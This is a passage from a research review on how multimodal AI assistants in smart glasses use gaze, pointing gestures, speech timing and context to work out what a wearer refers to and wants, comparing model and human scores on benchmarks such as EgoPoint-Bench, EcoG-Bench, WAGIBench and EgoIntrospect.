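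An 18-point gain shows that a model can use gaze when gaze is informative. But the benchmark's questions were built from gaze, so the gain doesn't measure how often gaze is informative in ordinary requests.

### Attention or intention?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoEverything*, were more cautious about what a look means. They also used recorded gaze to choose the objects for their questions, but treated it as a weak guide to attention and not as a stand-in for what the person intended. Their program could choose any object in a frame, with a probability that fell with distance from the gaze point:

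S ∝ exp(−d² / 2θ²)

d is the distance between the object and the gaze point, and θ controls how quickly the probability falls. Some of the questions are about things the wearer barely looked at, as when someone asks whether they left the lights on.

There is plenty of evidence that people's gaze doesn't always show what they intend. In the candle experiments, the director's words drew listeners' eyes to a candle that the director couldn't have meant. A wearer may look at the vinegar to compare its price, because its cap is loose, or because they are stuck and need help with the recipe. Gaze-controlled interfaces can therefore select things the user was only looking at. Designers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold.

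By contrast, Wilson and colleagues found that people's recent looks are good evidence of what they are about to do. They took 237 moments when someone was less than a second from touching an object and asked Meta's Llama 3.2 which visible object it would be. The model's accuracy rose to a peak of 49.5% when it was also told what the person had recently looked at. Gaze may be better evidence of what someone will touch than of what they mean in a request. People look at a mug before they grasp it because they need to see where the handle is, but they don't have to look at a bottle to say "order more of this".

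The G-VOILA results deal with requests directly and support the narrower claim that a single look is weak evidence of what a person means, while a long look that coincides with the word "this" is much stronger. Using gaze to choose both the frame and the place in it raised recall by more than 20 points when people left out the object's name. The objection therefore counts more against designs that treat the latest gaze point as the answer, as GazePointAR did, than against designs that use gaze as one likelihood among several.

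Designers can also ask people to look at an object on purpose to show what they mean, but deliberate looking is tiring. The lead researcher on GazePointAR reported tired eyes after more than fifteen minutes of use, and three of the sixteen people in the G-VOILA test found controlling their eye movements physically demanding. Deliberate looking also isn't fully reliable. In the coffee-shop study, people knew exactly which object they wanted, looked at it on purpose and pressed a button, but the program still got the outline wrong in 47% of trials.

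## Can current models follow a pointing finger?

A wearer can also show what they mean by pointing. Unlike a glance, which may be accidental, pointing is usually deliberate, and the glasses' ordinary camera can record it without an eye tracker. The assistant still has to work out which object the wearer is pointing at and, if they make several gestures, which word each gesture goes with.

### From the fingertip into the room

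The simplest model of pointing is a ray, a straight line that starts at the fingertip and continues into the scene:

x(t) = f + t × d

Here f is the position of the fingertip, d is the direction of the finger, and t is the distance along the ray. A program follows the ray outward and treats the first object the ray meets as the referent. As with gaze, an error in direction causes a larger miss at a greater distance. An error of five degrees puts the ray 5 cm off target at 60 cm and about 17 cm off at two metres.

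The picture is flat, so the program also has to estimate depth. Choosing whatever is closest to the hand in the image is easy and works when the wearer is touching the bottle, or nearly touching it, but it can fail from farther away. If the wearer stands two metres from the counter and points at the vinegar on a shelf above it, the hand is low in the picture, and the soy sauce on the counter may appear right beside the fingertip even though the finger points well above it.

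People also don't point quite as the ray suggests. *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures* reports that, at least for height, people's own pointing closely fits a line from the eye through the fingertip. The shortcut would work if the camera lens were at that eye, because the target would appear directly behind the fingertip, but the lens is usually off to one side. If the lens is 5 cm to the side of the eye, the fingertip is 60 cm away and the target is a bottle two metres away, a line from the lens through the fingertip passes about 12 cm to the side of the bottle, far enough to hit its neighbour. A program that knows the depths can correct for this by drawing the line from the eye.

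Some headsets track the user's hand and calculate a ray that shows where it is pointing. Gao and colleagues describe a robot-assembly system on the HoloLens 2 in which the user can point this ray at a part and pinch to confirm the choice. On simpler glasses, a vision-language model may have to work out where the hand is pointing from the image alone.

### One finger, one question

In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which include vision-language models, can follow a pointing finger. Their benchmark, EgoPoint-Bench, has 10,567 simulated samples and 1,162 real ones, each pairing an image with a question.

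To make a simulated image, a program placed a virtual person near an object, usually within three metres, in one of 1,838 scenes. It turned the camera towards the object and rotated a model hand until the index finger pointed at it. Then it cast a ray from the fingertip to the object and discarded the image if anything blocked the ray. For the real images, eight volunteers wore smart glasses in places such as shops, flats and zoos, pointed at things that interested them and named them aloud.

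The questions refer to the object with three levels of vagueness: "the object I am pointing at", "that thing over there" and "this". They cover what the object is, what it is for, where it is and any text on it. Some are trick questions, such as whether the object is a bicycle when the finger points at a traffic cone.

| | Simulated images | Real images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
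| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 72.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after extra training | 81.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| Chance | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

The models date from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published scores for their successors on EgoPoint-Bench or on EcoG-Bench, a stricter test from 2026, so it isn't clear how well the best models of December 2026 follow a pointing finger. The test set also has more simulated images than real ones, so simulated images count for more in the overall score. On real images, Gemini 3 Flash was about 24 points behind people, compared with 33 overall.

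Mentioning the gesture in the question did not reliably help. On simulated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% when the question said "the object I am pointing at" and 60% when it said only "this". On real images it scored 73% either way. A model that understood pointing but sometimes overlooked the hand should have done better when the question mentioned pointing.

Li, Gao and colleagues sorted 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B by cause. The two most common errors were choosing an object next to the finger and ignoring the gesture to choose something else that stood out. Less often, the model found the right object but answered the question about it incorrectly. In one real image, a user points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one, and both models answered "brown".

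### Does practice on simulated hands help?

The researchers then fine-tuned several models, training them further on examples of the task. They used only simulated images because a simulator can produce thousands of gestures with known targets. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 23 points on simulated images and 14 on real ones. It then matched Gemini 3 Pro on real images, but both still scored 24 points below people.

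Li, Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller real-world gain to the complexity of real pointing and real backgrounds. Another cause may be that the simulator aims the finger itself at the target, while people tend to place their fingertip on the line between their eye and the target. A model trained on simulated hands could learn a slightly wrong rule for real ones.

Some of the gain may also come from the models becoming more likely to reject a false suggestion, which is useful but doesn't require following the finger to the object. On real images, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 35 points on trick questions, but by only 13 on questions about basic features such as colour and category. An older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, improved by 26 points on trick questions and by only one on basic features. The trained models had also practised on the test's style of question, because Gemini 3 Pro generated questions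 for both the training and test images.

Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, separated the effect of training from the effect of better information about the hand. They tested models on 300 short videos recorded with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The model InternVL3-8B correctly answered 66.1% of questions about what the wearer was pointing at. Training it on pointing videos raised this to 68.5%, and also adding a description of the hand to each frame raised it to 75.0%. To produce that description, a separate program estimated the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand, and a small trainable layer converted them into a single item that the model could read alongside the image.

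Simpler ways of showing the hand's position worked less well. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip gave 70.2% accuracy, and drawing the 21 points on the picture lowered it to 57.1%, perhaps because the marks covered or distracted from the objects. The untrained model also did worse with the single clearest frame of the gesture (61.3%) than with 32 evenly spaced frames (66.1%), so one clear image doesn't replace a record of the movement.

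Models can also use the hand better if they reason about the ray explicitly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language*, asked models to draw a rectangle around the object in a still image, given the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "that boy". They counted an answer as correct if the area shared by the model's rectangle and the true one was more than half of the area the two covered together. The best existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, succeeded on 70.1% of real images. The researchers then had a Qwen3-VL model work in steps:

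1. Estimate the direction of the hand.
2. Extend a line from the hand across the picture and keep only the objects it crosses.
3. Compare those objects with the words, and reject them all if none fits well enough.

This raised accuracy to 81.8% without further training, compared with 91.8% for people.

Another of their tests suggests that models had been getting much of their accuracy from something other than the pointing gesture. Qwen3-VL-8B found the right object 56% of the time without being given the phrase or the hand's position. Giving it the hand's position raised this to 60%, and giving it the phrase raised it to 65%. The hand was visible in every picture, so the model may have used it even when it wasn't given the position. But people given only the hand's position succeeded 92% of the time, so the gesture contained far more information than the model extracted.

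### Matching a gesture to a word

When a user says "put this here" and points twice, the assistant has to match each gesture to the right word. The useful part of each gesture is the stroke, the brief peak of the movement. *Motion capture-based animated characters for the study of speech–gesture integration* describes the other phases, in which the hand prepares for the stroke, may hold its position afterwards, and then withdraws. A program that reads the finger's direction during preparation or withdrawal may pick out something the hand was only passing.

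The stroke of a pointing gesture usually happens at about the same time as the word it accompanies. According to *Gesture–speech physics in fluent speech and rhythmic upper limb movements*, a pointing hand reaches its furthest extension at the stressed syllable. People stop the hand earlier when they say "PA-pa" than when they say "pa-PA". Bolt's "Put-That-There" program relied on this link between pointing and speech.

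Gestures and speech line up less exactly in ordinary conversation. *Effect of auditory cues to lexical stress on the visual perception of gestural timing* cites a study in which the peak of a gesture and the accent in the speech were 17 milliseconds apart on average, but with a standard deviation of 341 milliseconds. The average can be near zero because early and late gestures cancel out. Suppose a speaker says "this" and "here" half a second apart, and the stroke for "here" comes 300 milliseconds early. That stroke is closer in time to "this". A program that matches each stroke to the nearest word would get it wrong, while one that also considers the order of the gestures could still get it right.

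### "Put this here"

*Listening with the Eyes* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of matching with EcoG-Bench, a set of 811 clips lasting 4 to 12 seconds, with speech in English or Chinese. In each clip, one person directs another in a kitchen, an office or an industrial setting. The director points while using words such as "this" and "there" instead of detailed descriptions, or in some clips points without speaking.

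The camera in EcoG-Bench appears to be on the head of the person following the instructions, so the hand in the picture belongs to someone else. A robot or a helper would have this view, but glasses on the person pointing would not. The geometry is also different. In the experiment that supported the eye-to-fingertip line, gestures seen from an observer's position fitted a line from the shoulder through the fingertip reasonably well. *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space* reports that people watching a pointer from the side on a screen don't mentally extend the arm in a straight line, and judge the target to be closer to shoulder height than it is. EcoG-Bench scores therefore don't directly measure how well a model would follow the wearer's own finger, although the problem of matching words to gestures is the same.

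For each object or place the director refers to, the model must give three answers:

- what it is, chosen from a list of 6 to 8 options
- where it is, as a point on the last frame
- when the director pointed at it, in milliseconds

The point must fall within the object's outline or, for a place such as "here", within 100 pixels of the correct spot. The time must fall within the stroke. The main score counts a referent as correct only if all three answers are right:

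correct = what × where × when

Each term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. A stricter score counts a whole clip as correct only if every referent is correct.

If a model has an 80% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, it gets all three answers about a referent right 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. "Put this here" has two referents and so needs six correct answers, which happens 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time.

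| | Referents correct, "Take this" | Referents correct, two referents | Whole clips correct, two referents | Referents correct, all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 10.6% | 1.8% | 17.0% |

The two-referent clips include "put this in front of this" as well as "put this here". Gemini 3 Pro got 1.8% of them right. If it had handled each referent as well as it handled "take this", it would have got about 0.292² = 8.5% right. It did worse than that because its accuracy on each referent also fell by almost two thirds. A second gesture gives the model something to confuse with the first, and if it swaps them, it gets both referents wrong.

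The joint score is stricter than most assistants need. A model that chooses the right bottle but gives a time just outside the stroke scores nothing, even though the wearer would get the right oil. Gemini 3 Pro named the right object or place for 64% of referents but got everything right for only 17%. However, a model choosing from only 6 to 8 options can sometimes be right by luck, and the time and position help show whether it followed the gesture.

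### A missing clock

Gemini 3 Pro did much better when Zhou and colleagues changed how they presented the same clips. They replaced the video file with two still frames per second, each labelled with its time, and a transcript that gave the start and end of every word. Its score rose from 17.0% to 42.9%. They then removed the two kinds of timing information one at a time:

| What the model received | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
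|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Frames and transcript, with all times | 42.9% | 48.1% |
| The same, without frame times | 21.7% | 30.4% |
| The same, without word times | 34.0% | 45.9% |

The gain came without any change to the model, so at least part of the problem with the video must lie in how the system prepares it or passes it to the model. Gemini 3 Pro lost most of its gain when the frame times were removed. Gemini 3 Flash kept more than half of its gain, so separate frames and a clean transcript seem to have helped it in other ways too.

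Some of the gain comes from the fact that the task requires a time in milliseconds, and a model can't read an exact time from a sequence of unlabelled pictures, however well it understands pointing. In clips where the director pointed silently, Gemini 3 Pro got the time right in 88.5% of cases with labelled frames and 20.9% without. The word times matter more for telling gestures apart. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on clips with three or four referents fell from 34% to 22%.

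The comparison was also not quite fair to the video version, because people had checked and corrected the transcript. A real assistant would have to rely on automatic speech recognition, possibly with background noise such as a running tap.

Better timing information doesn't solve the whole problem, though. With all the times available, Gemini 3 Pro gave the right time for 76.5% of referents but got the time, object and position all right for only 42.9%. So for about a third of all referents, it correctly identified when the director pointed but got the object or its position wrong. Those errors look more like failures of vision or reasoning than of timing.

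Developers of smart glasses may find the timing errors easier to fix. The glasses can record when they captured each frame and sound, so developers can pass those times to the model without waiting for a better model. The results with hand positions and explicit rays suggest ways to reduce the remaining errors.

### Rewriting "it" before looking

People often use "it" or "that" for something they have already named, without pointing again. *MM-Conv* (Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 6.7 hours of conversation between pairs of people in virtual reality. One person showed the other around a simulated flat, playing, for example, a new tenant boasting about it. Nearly half of the main speaker's 4,211 references were pronouns.

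In one test, vision-language models received the picture from the speaker's viewpoint and had to draw a rectangle around the object the speaker meant. Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 6% of pronouns when it received only the current remark, and on 30% when it also received the earlier conversation.

They then split the task in two. Qwen2.5-VL first read the conversation, without the picture, and replaced the vague phrase with a clear one, such as "the wall painting" for "it". A model then used the new phrase to look for the object in the picture. When Qwen2.5-VL did both steps, its accuracy on pronouns rose from 30% to 50%. When Florence-2, a smaller vision model, did the second step, its accuracy rose from 26% to 49%.

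Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a description but can't follow a conversation, reached 57% with the rewritten phrases. The earlier failures on pronouns therefore happened largely because the models couldn't work out what the words meant, not because they couldn't find the object. The models were already old when the paper appeared, so a newer one might gain less from having the phrases rewritten.

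Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the conversation was about the oil but the rewriter writes "the vinegar", the second program will look for the wrong bottle. The researchers found that 83% of the rewrites still referred to the right object.

The rewriter can't use gestures either, because it never sees the picture. Online participants who saw the picture and only one remark from the conversation clicked on the right object for 37% of pronouns. Deichler and colleagues think the speaker's visible pointing hand probably helped the participants. Vision-language models often chose the hand, or something conspicuous near it.

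If the wearer has just been discussing the olive oil and says "order more of it", an assistant can use the transcript to replace "it" with "the olive oil". But when the wearer points at a bottle and says "order more of this" without having mentioned any of the bottles, the transcript doesn't show which one they mean, so the assistant has to work out where they are pointing.

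## Can models infer the goal behind a request?

Suppose the wearer points at a bottle of soy sauce and asks, "What about this?" Even if the assistant correctly identifies the bottle, the same question and gesture could be asking for different things. A wearer who is comparing prices wants to know what the bottle costs. One whose dinner guest can't eat wheat wants to know whether the sauce is safe, since most soy sauce contains wheat. One who has run out of fish sauce wants to know whether soy sauce would do instead.

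An assistant has to identify both the object a user means and the user's goal. If it picks the right object 90% of the time and, when it does, infers the right goal 60% of the time, it gets both right in 54% of requests. Picking the right object every time would raise that only to 60%.

The video can even make the goal harder to infer, because it mostly shows what the wearer is doing, which may have little to do with the request. A wearer who is frying onions and asks to order more oil doesn't want help with the onions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for egocentric assistants, includes a prompt that warns models about this and tells them to treat the wearer's words as the main evidence of the action they want, and to use the video to work out things like what "this" refers to.

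*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes inferring a wearer's goals as a research aim at Meta. To measure progress, researchers need to know what the wearer wanted, and a recording doesn't show that.

### Where the right answer comes from

Much of the work on egocentric video uses Ego4D, a collection of about 3,670 hours of recordings from 923 people. It includes narrations, short written descriptions of what the camera wearer is doing. *EgoIntrospect* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier question-answering benchmarks, five of which take some or all of their videos from Ego4D.

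Researchers often give the narrations to a language model and have it write the questions and answers. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a benchmark called PARSE-Ego4D used this approach for goals, with 19,255 items from 10,133 videos. The approach can cover thousands of situations with little effort. But if a narration describes someone picking up an oil bottle and looking at it, a label saying they wanted to buy more is only a guess. A high score on such labels shows that a model's answers match another model's guesses about what a person in that scene might plausibly want. Human annotators can remove silly suggestions, but they are also guessing what the person wanted.

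The recordings also weren't made with an assistant in mind. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the recordings include too few moments when one would be most useful, such as when someone leaves the house without their keys. *LifeEval* (2026) argues more broadly that most egocentric benchmarks use questions about past events and have little connection to what the user is trying to do.

Researchers can also write the goal first and have someone act it out. They then know the right answer before recording starts, and can test whether the person's behaviour gives enough clues to infer it. But they can't use these recordings to learn how often people have such goals, or whether people who really have them behave like the actors.

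Researchers can also ask the wearer what they wanted. Only this approach can reveal a want that nobody else would have guessed, but it depends on the wearer noticing the want, remembering it and describing it honestly. A wearer who reviews a recording a week later may give a tidier reason for a request than the one they had at the time.

### WAGIBench: acting out a goal

Veerabadran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, took the scripted approach in their benchmark, WAGIBench. They wrote 165 short scenarios, and 348 participants acted them out in Project Aria glasses, producing 3,477 usable recordings totaling 29 hours. In one scenario, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin and then stands in front of a different kind of item. The goal is to look up whether that item can be recycled.

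The participants don't ask an assistant for anything. The model has to infer what they would want from four kinds of context:

- video from the glasses
- a transcript of any speech
- "digital" context, meaning the contents of seven apps, such as a calendar, messages and notes
- "longitudinal" context, meaning descriptions of up to five earlier recordings of the same participant, with the action each one led to

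To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had a language model create the digital context by inventing app contents for fictional people. Every recording comes with all four kinds of context, but usually only some are relevant. The apps contain a useful clue for 856 recordings, and earlier recordings contain one for 535.

The goals in WAGIBench are closer to the actions requested than to the reasons behind them. The answers are things an app could do, such as "add bread to the grocery list", and about two thirds are searches. A model can therefore get full marks without knowing whether the wearer wants bread for tonight or wants to always have some at home.

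Veerabadran and colleagues tested models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose among the scripted goal and three goals from other scenarios. In the generative version, the model wrote the goal itself, using a template that listed the available types of action. Another language model then scored each answer 1 if it was very relevant, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if irrelevant.

| Model | Multiple choice | Generated goals |
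|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 43.1% | 32.0% |

These multiple-choice scores are averages across two versions of the questions, one with wrong options that are easy to rule out and one with harder ones. To compare models with people, the researchers used 584 questions from recordings where the clues were in the video or speech and the annotators had agreed closely. On the harder version, people got 93% right and the best model got 84%. On the easier version, people got 97% and the best model got 91%.

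All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current ones would do.

### Why generated goals score so much lower

GPT-4.1's 55% is an average score, not necessarily the share of its goals that were relevant. A model would score 55% if 40% of its goals were very relevant, 30% were borderline and 30% were irrelevant.

Much of the gap arises because a list of options lets a model find the right goal by eliminating wrong ones. Suppose a model could think of the right goal by itself half the time. If, the rest of the time, it could rule out two of the three wrong options and guess between the remaining two, it would score 75% on multiple choice. The wrong options were also easier to rule out because they came from other scenarios and often didn't fit the scene. When the goal was to search for how to train a dog to sit, even the harder set included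 searching for how to take care of a tree.

The options also supply the details. A model that notices someone looking at an oil bottle may be able to choose "shop for olive oil" over "set a timer for pasta", but to write the goal itself, it has to decide whether they want to buy the oil, look up a recipe or check how long it keeps. The two tests seem to measure somewhat different abilities. In the table, the small Qwen model beats Llama by 28 points on multiple choice but trails it by 7 when both have to write the goal. (Llama was at a disadvantage in both tests, because it received only one frame of each video and the others received 32.)

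Multiple-choice scoring can also count a reasonable answer as wrong. In one recording, someone draws a vase. The scripted goal was to search for images of vases and flowers, but every human rater chose drawing tutorials, so people scored zero on that question. In the generative test, the judge may accept a different goal if it fits the scene.

To test the judge, the researchers had people watch the videos and rate the generated goals, then checked how often the judge ranked pairs of goals in the same order as the raters. It agreed with them 76.8% of the time, about as often as another person did (75.2%). The judge is therefore a fair substitute for a human rater, but people often disagree about which of two goals is more relevant.

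The comparison between people and models is 93% against 84%. Nobody asked people to write goals from scratch, so the 55% has no human score to compare it with, and subtracting it from 93% would not give the gap between people and models.

Models sometimes fail to combine clues that people combine easily. In one recording, a person looks at their laundry and checks a coin purse. All the human raters inferred that the person wanted to find a laundromat, but only half the models did, and others chose a search about cleaning a vacuum cleaner.

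### What each kind of context adds

The researchers also compared models that received only the video with models that also received the other relevant context. The added context improved scores by up to 35% on multiple choice and 30% on generated goals. Speech helped the most. In one recording, the video shows a sports court, and someone who has just been hurt says they should look for a chiropractor online. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got the goal wrong from the video alone, but suggested searching for an appointment when it also had the transcript.

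The apps and earlier recordings helped less. Veerabadran and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material made the useful clue harder to find, so they removed it. Scores then rose by up to another 12% for the apps and 5.6% for the earlier recordings. Large models gained less from this because they were already better at ignoring irrelevant material. Small and medium-sized models did worse when they received all four kinds of context together, which is a problem for glasses because a model has to be small to run on them.

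In one recording, which resembles the request for more oil, the wearer is about to run out of bread. They had added pasta to their grocery list in an earlier recording. Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed the connection when it received all five earlier recordings. When it received only the relevant one, it suggested adding bread and milk to the list. The judge gave it half marks, presumably because nothing indicated that the wearer needed milk.

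Removing the irrelevant material doesn't always help. Another wearer's calendar showed a university application due in three days, and a Christmas tree was in the background. Even with only the calendar entry to consider, the model suggested looking up ideas for decorating the tree.

### EgoIntrospect: requests from the wearers themselves

Wang and colleagues recorded 60 people for about three hours each during activities they had chosen, such as shopping, eating out or visiting an exhibition. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, a smart ring and two wrist devices. Whenever they wanted help, they said "Hey Assistant" and made a request to an imagined assistant, since no real one was there to answer.

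Within a week, the participants returned to the laboratory, checked the transcript of each request and wrote down what a good answer should include. If they had said "this" or "it", they drew a box around what they meant. These notes matter because the spoken words can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a wearer says of a piece of ginger, "This is rotten, please add it to my shopping list." The wearer wants fresh ginger, not the rotten piece that "it" refers to.

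The researchers built several tests from recordings of 15 participants they had set aside. Four of them concern what the wearer wants from an assistant:

- **Request prediction:** The researchers muted the request and had the model choose what the wearer had asked from four options. Google's Gemini wrote the three wrong ones to be plausible in the same scene.
- **Tool selection:** The model received the words of the request and had to choose which of 33 tools, such as a map or a shopping service, an assistant would need, if any.
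- **Proactive timing:** The model judged whether the wearer would be open to an interruption.
- **Valuable interactions:** The model chose which of four offers of help the wearer had said they would accept. The other three were offers for the same stretch of video that the wearer had not accepted.

| Test | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request prediction | 25% | 65.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 79.3% |
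| Tool selection | – | 52.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 66.7% |
| Proactive timing | 50% | 66.9% (Qwen3-Omni-30B) | 69.0% |
| Valuable interactions | 25% | 55.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 68.0% |

The human scores come from only 29 questions on timing and 50 on valuable interactions, answered by strangers to the wearer. A partner or close friend would probably do better, so these scores are not an upper limit for an assistant that knows its wearer well.

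Request prediction is harder than a real assistant's job in one way, because the model doesn't hear the request, and easier in another, because the clip continues for 30 seconds after the request and may show what the wearer did next.

Knowing the exact words wasn't enough for tool selection either. An answer counted as correct only if it included every necessary tool and no irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Flash found all the necessary tools in 72% of the requests that needed any, about as often as people did, but it included an irrelevant tool in 62.5% of its answers, compared with 27% for people. Its overall score was 34.5%, while a program that always answered "no tool needed" would have scored at least 32%, because 96 of the 298 requests needed none. The reference answers for this task are also less direct evidence of what wearers wanted than those for the other tasks, because a language model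 worked out the necessary tools from the request and the wearer's notes.

When judging whether the wearer was open to interruption, people scored 68.4 and the best model 60.7 on a measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. Without that weighting, the best model score looks close to the human one, but the correct answer was "yes" for about 60% of the clips, so a program could score 60% by always answering "yes".

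For the test of valuable interactions, Gemini 3 Flash generated the options, which were offers of help based on the video, the wearer's gaze and a personal profile. It produced an average of 25.9 offers for each stretch of up to five minutes, and the wearers accepted 2.2 of them. Some wearers may have stopped choosing after finding a few they liked, but the result still suggests that an offer can suit the scene and the person's profile without being welcome.

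Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B both failed on 411 of the 1,161 questions, and they chose the same wrong offer of help on 72% of those. In one clip, the wearer was trying out a video game in a shop. Both models offered to help choose a game mode, which was visible on the screen. The wearer preferred to be reminded which key the shop assistant had said was for jumping. People could work this out from the earlier conversation and from how the wearer was moving.

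When a wearer asks an assistant to remember something, the assistant also has to infer how long the wearer will need it. A wearer who says "help me remember this" about a parking space may need it only until the evening, while one who says it about a bottle of wine may want to buy it again next year. In another test, models had to judge whether a wearer would need the information for more than 24 hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 85.4% of the time and people 88.9%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 74%.

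### Gaze, speech and personal examples

Wang and colleagues tested two models with increasing amounts of information. They began with the video alone, then added a red circle showing where the wearer was looking, a transcript, and finally one or two earlier examples from the same wearer. For valuable interactions, for instance, each example was an offer the wearer had accepted.

| What the model received | Request prediction, Kimi K2.5 | Request prediction, Qwen3-VL-8B | Valuable interactions, Kimi K2.5 | Valuable interactions, Qwen3-VL-8B |
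|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 43.3% | 30.5% | 47.3% | 42.7% |
| + gaze | 45.3% | 30.1% | 46.3% | 42.3% |
| + transcript | 48.1% | 40.8% | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| + personal examples | 50.4% | 39.8% | 54.9% | 49.0% |

Gaze made little difference here, although it had raised recall by more than 20 points in G-VOILA when people left out an object's name. Gaze can help a system find an object, as that test required, but a wearer may look at the soy sauce in the same way whether they want its price or its ingredients. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the circle may have distracted the models, or that one frame per second was too few to follow the wearer's eyes.

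Gaze was more useful for judging whether a wearer wanted to record what was happening. Kimi K2.5 got 64% of those questions right with gaze and 44% without it. This may be because the way someone looks around is a sign of interest.

The transcript helped both models with request prediction, even though the request itself was left out, and with valuable interactions. It didn't help with tool selection, where the models already had the wearer's words. Kimi K2.5's accuracy on that test fell from 50% to 44% when the transcript was added, perhaps because the extra conversation led it to choose tools the wearer didn't need.

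Personal examples helped more with timing than with the two tests in the table. They raised Kimi K2.5's timing accuracy from 60% to 68%. People differ in how much they mind being interrupted, and a single clip doesn't show that. In the table, the largest gain was about two points, and Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly worse on request prediction with the examples. The last row also covers a slightly different set of questions, because the examples had to be removed from the test. One or two examples is very little compared with what an assistant could learn over a year, so these results can't show how much personal history could help.

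### How wearers phrase their questions

Benchmark questions are also phrased differently from those people ask in real use. Tang and colleagues give the example of "Is the light off in the video?", which is typical of earlier benchmarks. A wearer would be more likely to ask, "Did I forget to turn off the lights?"

The difference affects what counts as a helpful answer. A model can answer the benchmark's question by finding a frame that shows the light. But the wearer's question implies that the lights should be off and that the wearer may no longer be at home. They want to know whether the lights were on when they last left the room, and if the lights are still on, they may want the assistant to turn them off.

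Wearers also ask about a recording while it is still running. In EgoEverything, Tang and colleagues' benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each question comes at a random moment at least three minutes after the relevant object appeared. One small model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, was 49% accurate on the tenth of questions with the shortest delays and 33% accurate on the tenth with the longest. On the whole benchmark, people averaged 83.5%, and the best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now very old, scored 63.1%.

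The questions in EgoEverything imitate how people talk. Language models wrote them, and 12 annotators reviewed them, removing or rewriting poor ones. The annotators could tell whether a question sounded natural and had a correct answer, but not whether the person in the video would have asked it. EgoIntrospect provides better evidence of what people would ask, because its requests came from the wearers.

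### Are scripted goals easier to guess?

WAGIBench may make the task look easier than it is, because each scenario was designed to contain clues to the goal. Recordings that didn't follow the script or seemed unnatural were rejected, and the accepted ones were trimmed from 155 hours to 29 by cutting material outside the script. Real wearers spend much of their time doing things unrelated to their next request, so an assistant has to work out which moments matter.

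Some participants almost stated the goal outright. In one recording, a person reading a list of tasks says, "I'm not sure how to file my taxes", and the correct answer is to search for how to file taxes. Someone alone at home might frown at the list without saying anything.

The human scores seem to support the objection. People got 93% on WAGIBench's scripted goals, but 79% on EgoIntrospect's request prediction and 68% on its valuable interactions. But WAGIBench took its wrong options from other scenarios, while EgoIntrospect used requests and offers that suited the same scene, which would make its questions harder even if the goals had been scripted. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test scripted and unscripted goals with wrong options chosen the same way.

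Scripted goals can also be harder to guess in some ways. WAGIBench's calendars and messages belong to invented people, so they can't match the participant's life as real ones would. A participant who is only pretending to worry about running out of bread may leave out small signs, such as checking the cupboard again.

EgoIntrospect isn't entirely natural either. The researchers suggested that participants make at least 20 general requests during a session, and advised them to choose activities where questions would come up. Participants may therefore have made some requests to reach the target. Most were in their early twenties, and 41 of the 60 were Chinese, so their requests may not be typical of other wearers.

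The objection is strongest against the multiple-choice results, because readers could easily mistake a score of 84% for an assistant's accuracy in daily use. If scripted goals are easier to guess, the same models would probably do worse with real ones, so the 55% for generated goals is probably too high as well. However, WAGIBench gave the models no request to work from, while a wearer who says "order more of this" has at least told the assistant that they want to buy something.

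## Do models distinguish what has been agreed from what has only been seen?

Suppose two bottles of olive oil stand on the counter, a cheap one for frying and an expensive one for salads. The wearer says "order more of this", the assistant asks "the olive oil?", and the wearer says "yes". They seem to agree, but the wearer may mean the cheap oil while the assistant has picked the expensive one.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) distinguishes potential common ground from established common ground. Potential common ground is what two people could come to share, such as the bottles that both can see. It becomes established once they have confirmed in conversation that they mean the same thing. "The olive oil" could still mean either bottle, so the wearer's "yes" does not establish that both parties mean the same one.

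### The parked van

The researchers used the MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded conversations published in 1991, to test whether models can distinguish what has been agreed from what has only been seen. In each conversation, one person, the giver, has a map with a route on it. The other, the follower, has to draw the route on a similar map from the giver's instructions. Neither can see the other's map. Some landmarks appear on only one map, some have different names on the two maps, and in each of the 16 pairs of maps one landmark appears twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

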